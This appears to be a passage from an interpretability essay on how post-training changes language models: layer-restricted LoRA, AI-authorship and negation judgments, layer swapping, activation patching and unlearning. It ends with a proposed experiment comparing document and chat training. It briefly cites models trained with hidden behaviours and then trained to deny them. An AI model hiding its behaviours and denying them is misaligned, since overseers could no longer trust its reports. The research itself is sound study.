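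The layers that changed most weren't the most useful ones to train. The researchers restricted LoRA updates to one part of the network and kept the number of trainable weights nearly constant. Training a single fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers, away from both ends of the network, gave 37.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 28% for training all layers. In the 1B model, training only the final fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

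These results concern mathematics and provide little evidence about values. Zhao and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models. This could have shown which layers mattered in existing assistants, but the effects were too small to tell. In one example, accuracy changed by only 0.001 to 0.003.

### A judgment that models represent but misread

A late change in activations can have an early cause. Laubrock tested for this with a task in which the correct answer is known and style hardly matters. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, judged whether short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries in German came from a human or an AI. The models answered with one word, and the plain prompt had no chat markers.

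The answer score was the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). If $A$ is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, the model's sensitivity is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A $d'$ of zero is chance, and 1.35 means that the model orders 83% of pairs correctly. A negative value means that human texts tend to look more like AI texts to the model than real AI texts do. A general bias towards one answer can't cause this, because it would shift all the scores equally.

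Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. But the models' answers were often near chance or below it. After post-training, for example, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. The models therefore contained the information they needed but didn't use it properly. That information wasn't especially sophisticated, since classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes.

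Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons and lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average across the six model families. The average decline was similar with other wordings of the prompt, but individual results varied a lot. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings. In the models with checkpoints from each stage, most of the decline came during chat fine-tuning. Including sixteen labelled examples in the prompt often helped but didn't close the gap between base and post-trained models.

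Post-training also changed how the models used information in the prompt. When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds that a text is by AI should rise by $\ln 16$, about 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six post-trained models they rose by 3.67 to 10.93, though part of this increase occurred because the models generally gave more extreme scores.

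### Post-training can also repair an answer

The same models judged negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here post-training often helped. The highest $d'$ this test could measure was 4.54:

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answer, base | Answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
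| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models rarely gave either of the two permitted answers, so their scores are less reliable. In the Apertus base model, a probe could separate true from false statements perfectly, yet the model tended to label true statements false and false statements true. The base models' answers may have depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not".

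The training data may explain the two directions. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but a keyword search found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text. To test the effect of such data, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgments of who had written German news texts. With correct labels, $d'$ reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but both values were close to zero with random labels.

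On the chat messages, however, training on correct news labels lowered $d'$ to −0.58. The signs of AI authorship in news were signs of human authorship in casual messages, and a probe trained on news in the base model made the same mistake. The probe's scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. Fine-tuning had apparently connected the answer to a feature that the base model already represented, and the model then used that feature where it didn't apply. This experiment didn't reproduce the decline caused by the official fine-tuning, so the source of that decline is still unknown.

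### Early weights and later positions

To locate the change, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the chat-fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59. The opposite hybrid, with the upper 24 layers from the base model, scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

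The weights in the early layers therefore mattered a great deal, but combining layers from two models also had its own effects, since both Apertus hybrids fell outside the range of the models they came from. On the chat messages, using the base model's early layers mostly removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using the fine-tuned model's early layers didn't produce it. For negated statements, the repair depended mainly on the middle layers.

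In activation patching halfway through the network, exchanging the models' activations at the words of the summary had no effect on the judgment. Exchanging them at the question and answer cue that followed transferred the difference between the models. By that depth, the models differed mostly in how they used the text.

This separation was less clear in the lower layers. In Apertus, activations at the summary's words accounted for part of the change. In OLMo 2, activations at the statement accounted for up to 82% of the repair for negated statements at layer 12. Fine-tuning had changed both how OLMo 2 represented the statement and how it used that representation.

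These findings count against the view that post-training affects only output style. The models' judgments changed even in one-word answers, which are too short to include a friendlier opening or a neater list, and the change involved weights far from the output. The findings also partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the models already had the relevant information and a modest amount of training could redirect how they used it. However, the representations also changed in some cases, and in some models post-training reduced the information available where the answer forms.

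A change in early layers isn't necessarily deep, if "deep" means a stable disposition. The models trained on news labels failed to generalise to chat messages, and nobody tested whether their new judgments would persist if the models were challenged or trained further.

### Do chats change only the late layers?

One possible argument for documents is that chat fine-tuning mainly alters late layers, so it can only redirect what the earlier layers have computed. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, may seem to support this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B to forget well-known concepts, then restored one component at a time to its original state. Their recovery score is

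$$R = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{restored}}}{E_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where $E$ is the average squared difference between a model's raw output scores and the original model's. Restoring the value vectors, which store knowledge in the feed-forward blocks, recovered almost nothing, with $R$ below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients $m_i$ in just the last two or three layers raised $R$ to at least 0.8. Fine-tuning had left the knowledge in place and changed how the model retrieved it.

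But this training used passages from the models' pretraining corpora or a close copy, not chat transcripts, so it can show at most that fine-tuning on ordinary text has mostly late effects. The training was also meant to suppress knowledge, which may work differently from teaching a trait.

The experiment doesn't show that the late weights caused the effect, because changes in earlier layers can also alter the coefficients in a late layer by changing the activations that reach it. Hong and colleagues found that restoring the original attention activity helped restore the coefficients in the final layers.

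The other findings don't support a simple rule either. In the layer-by-layer analysis, the final layers changed the most, but training the middle layers worked better. Early weights had a large effect on authorship judgments. None of these findings shows that training on documents changes layers that training on chats doesn't.

### Comparing documents and chats from the inside

None of these studies compares a trait taught through documents with the same trait taught through chats. Sheshadri and colleagues' models with hidden behaviours could be used for this comparison, but only the versions from before they were trained to deny those behaviours.

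A cleaner experiment would use three copies of one base model. As in a fair reversal test, the first would train on documents saying that Marlow admits doubt, the second on chats that teach this equally well, and the third, a control, on unrelated text. The documents and chats would need the same content and the same number of tokens that count toward the loss, and all three copies would go through the same post-training.

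A probe for whether the model can answer a question would probably work in all three copies, because the base model may already represent this. The researcher should therefore remove the direction the probe finds and check whether Marlow still admits doubt, removing random directions of the same size as a control. If Marlow stops admitting doubt in the document-trained copy but not in the chat-trained one, the documents have tied doubt more closely to the model's representation of whether it can answer, while the chats may have trained it to respond to something more superficial, such as the wording of a question. If Marlow stops in both, the two formats have taught a similar mechanism.

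The researcher could also patch activations between the copies, separately at the question and where the answer begins. This would test whether the formats changed how the model represents a question or how it uses that representation. All these tests would need to include unfamiliar tasks and users who insist on an answer, with and without chat markers.
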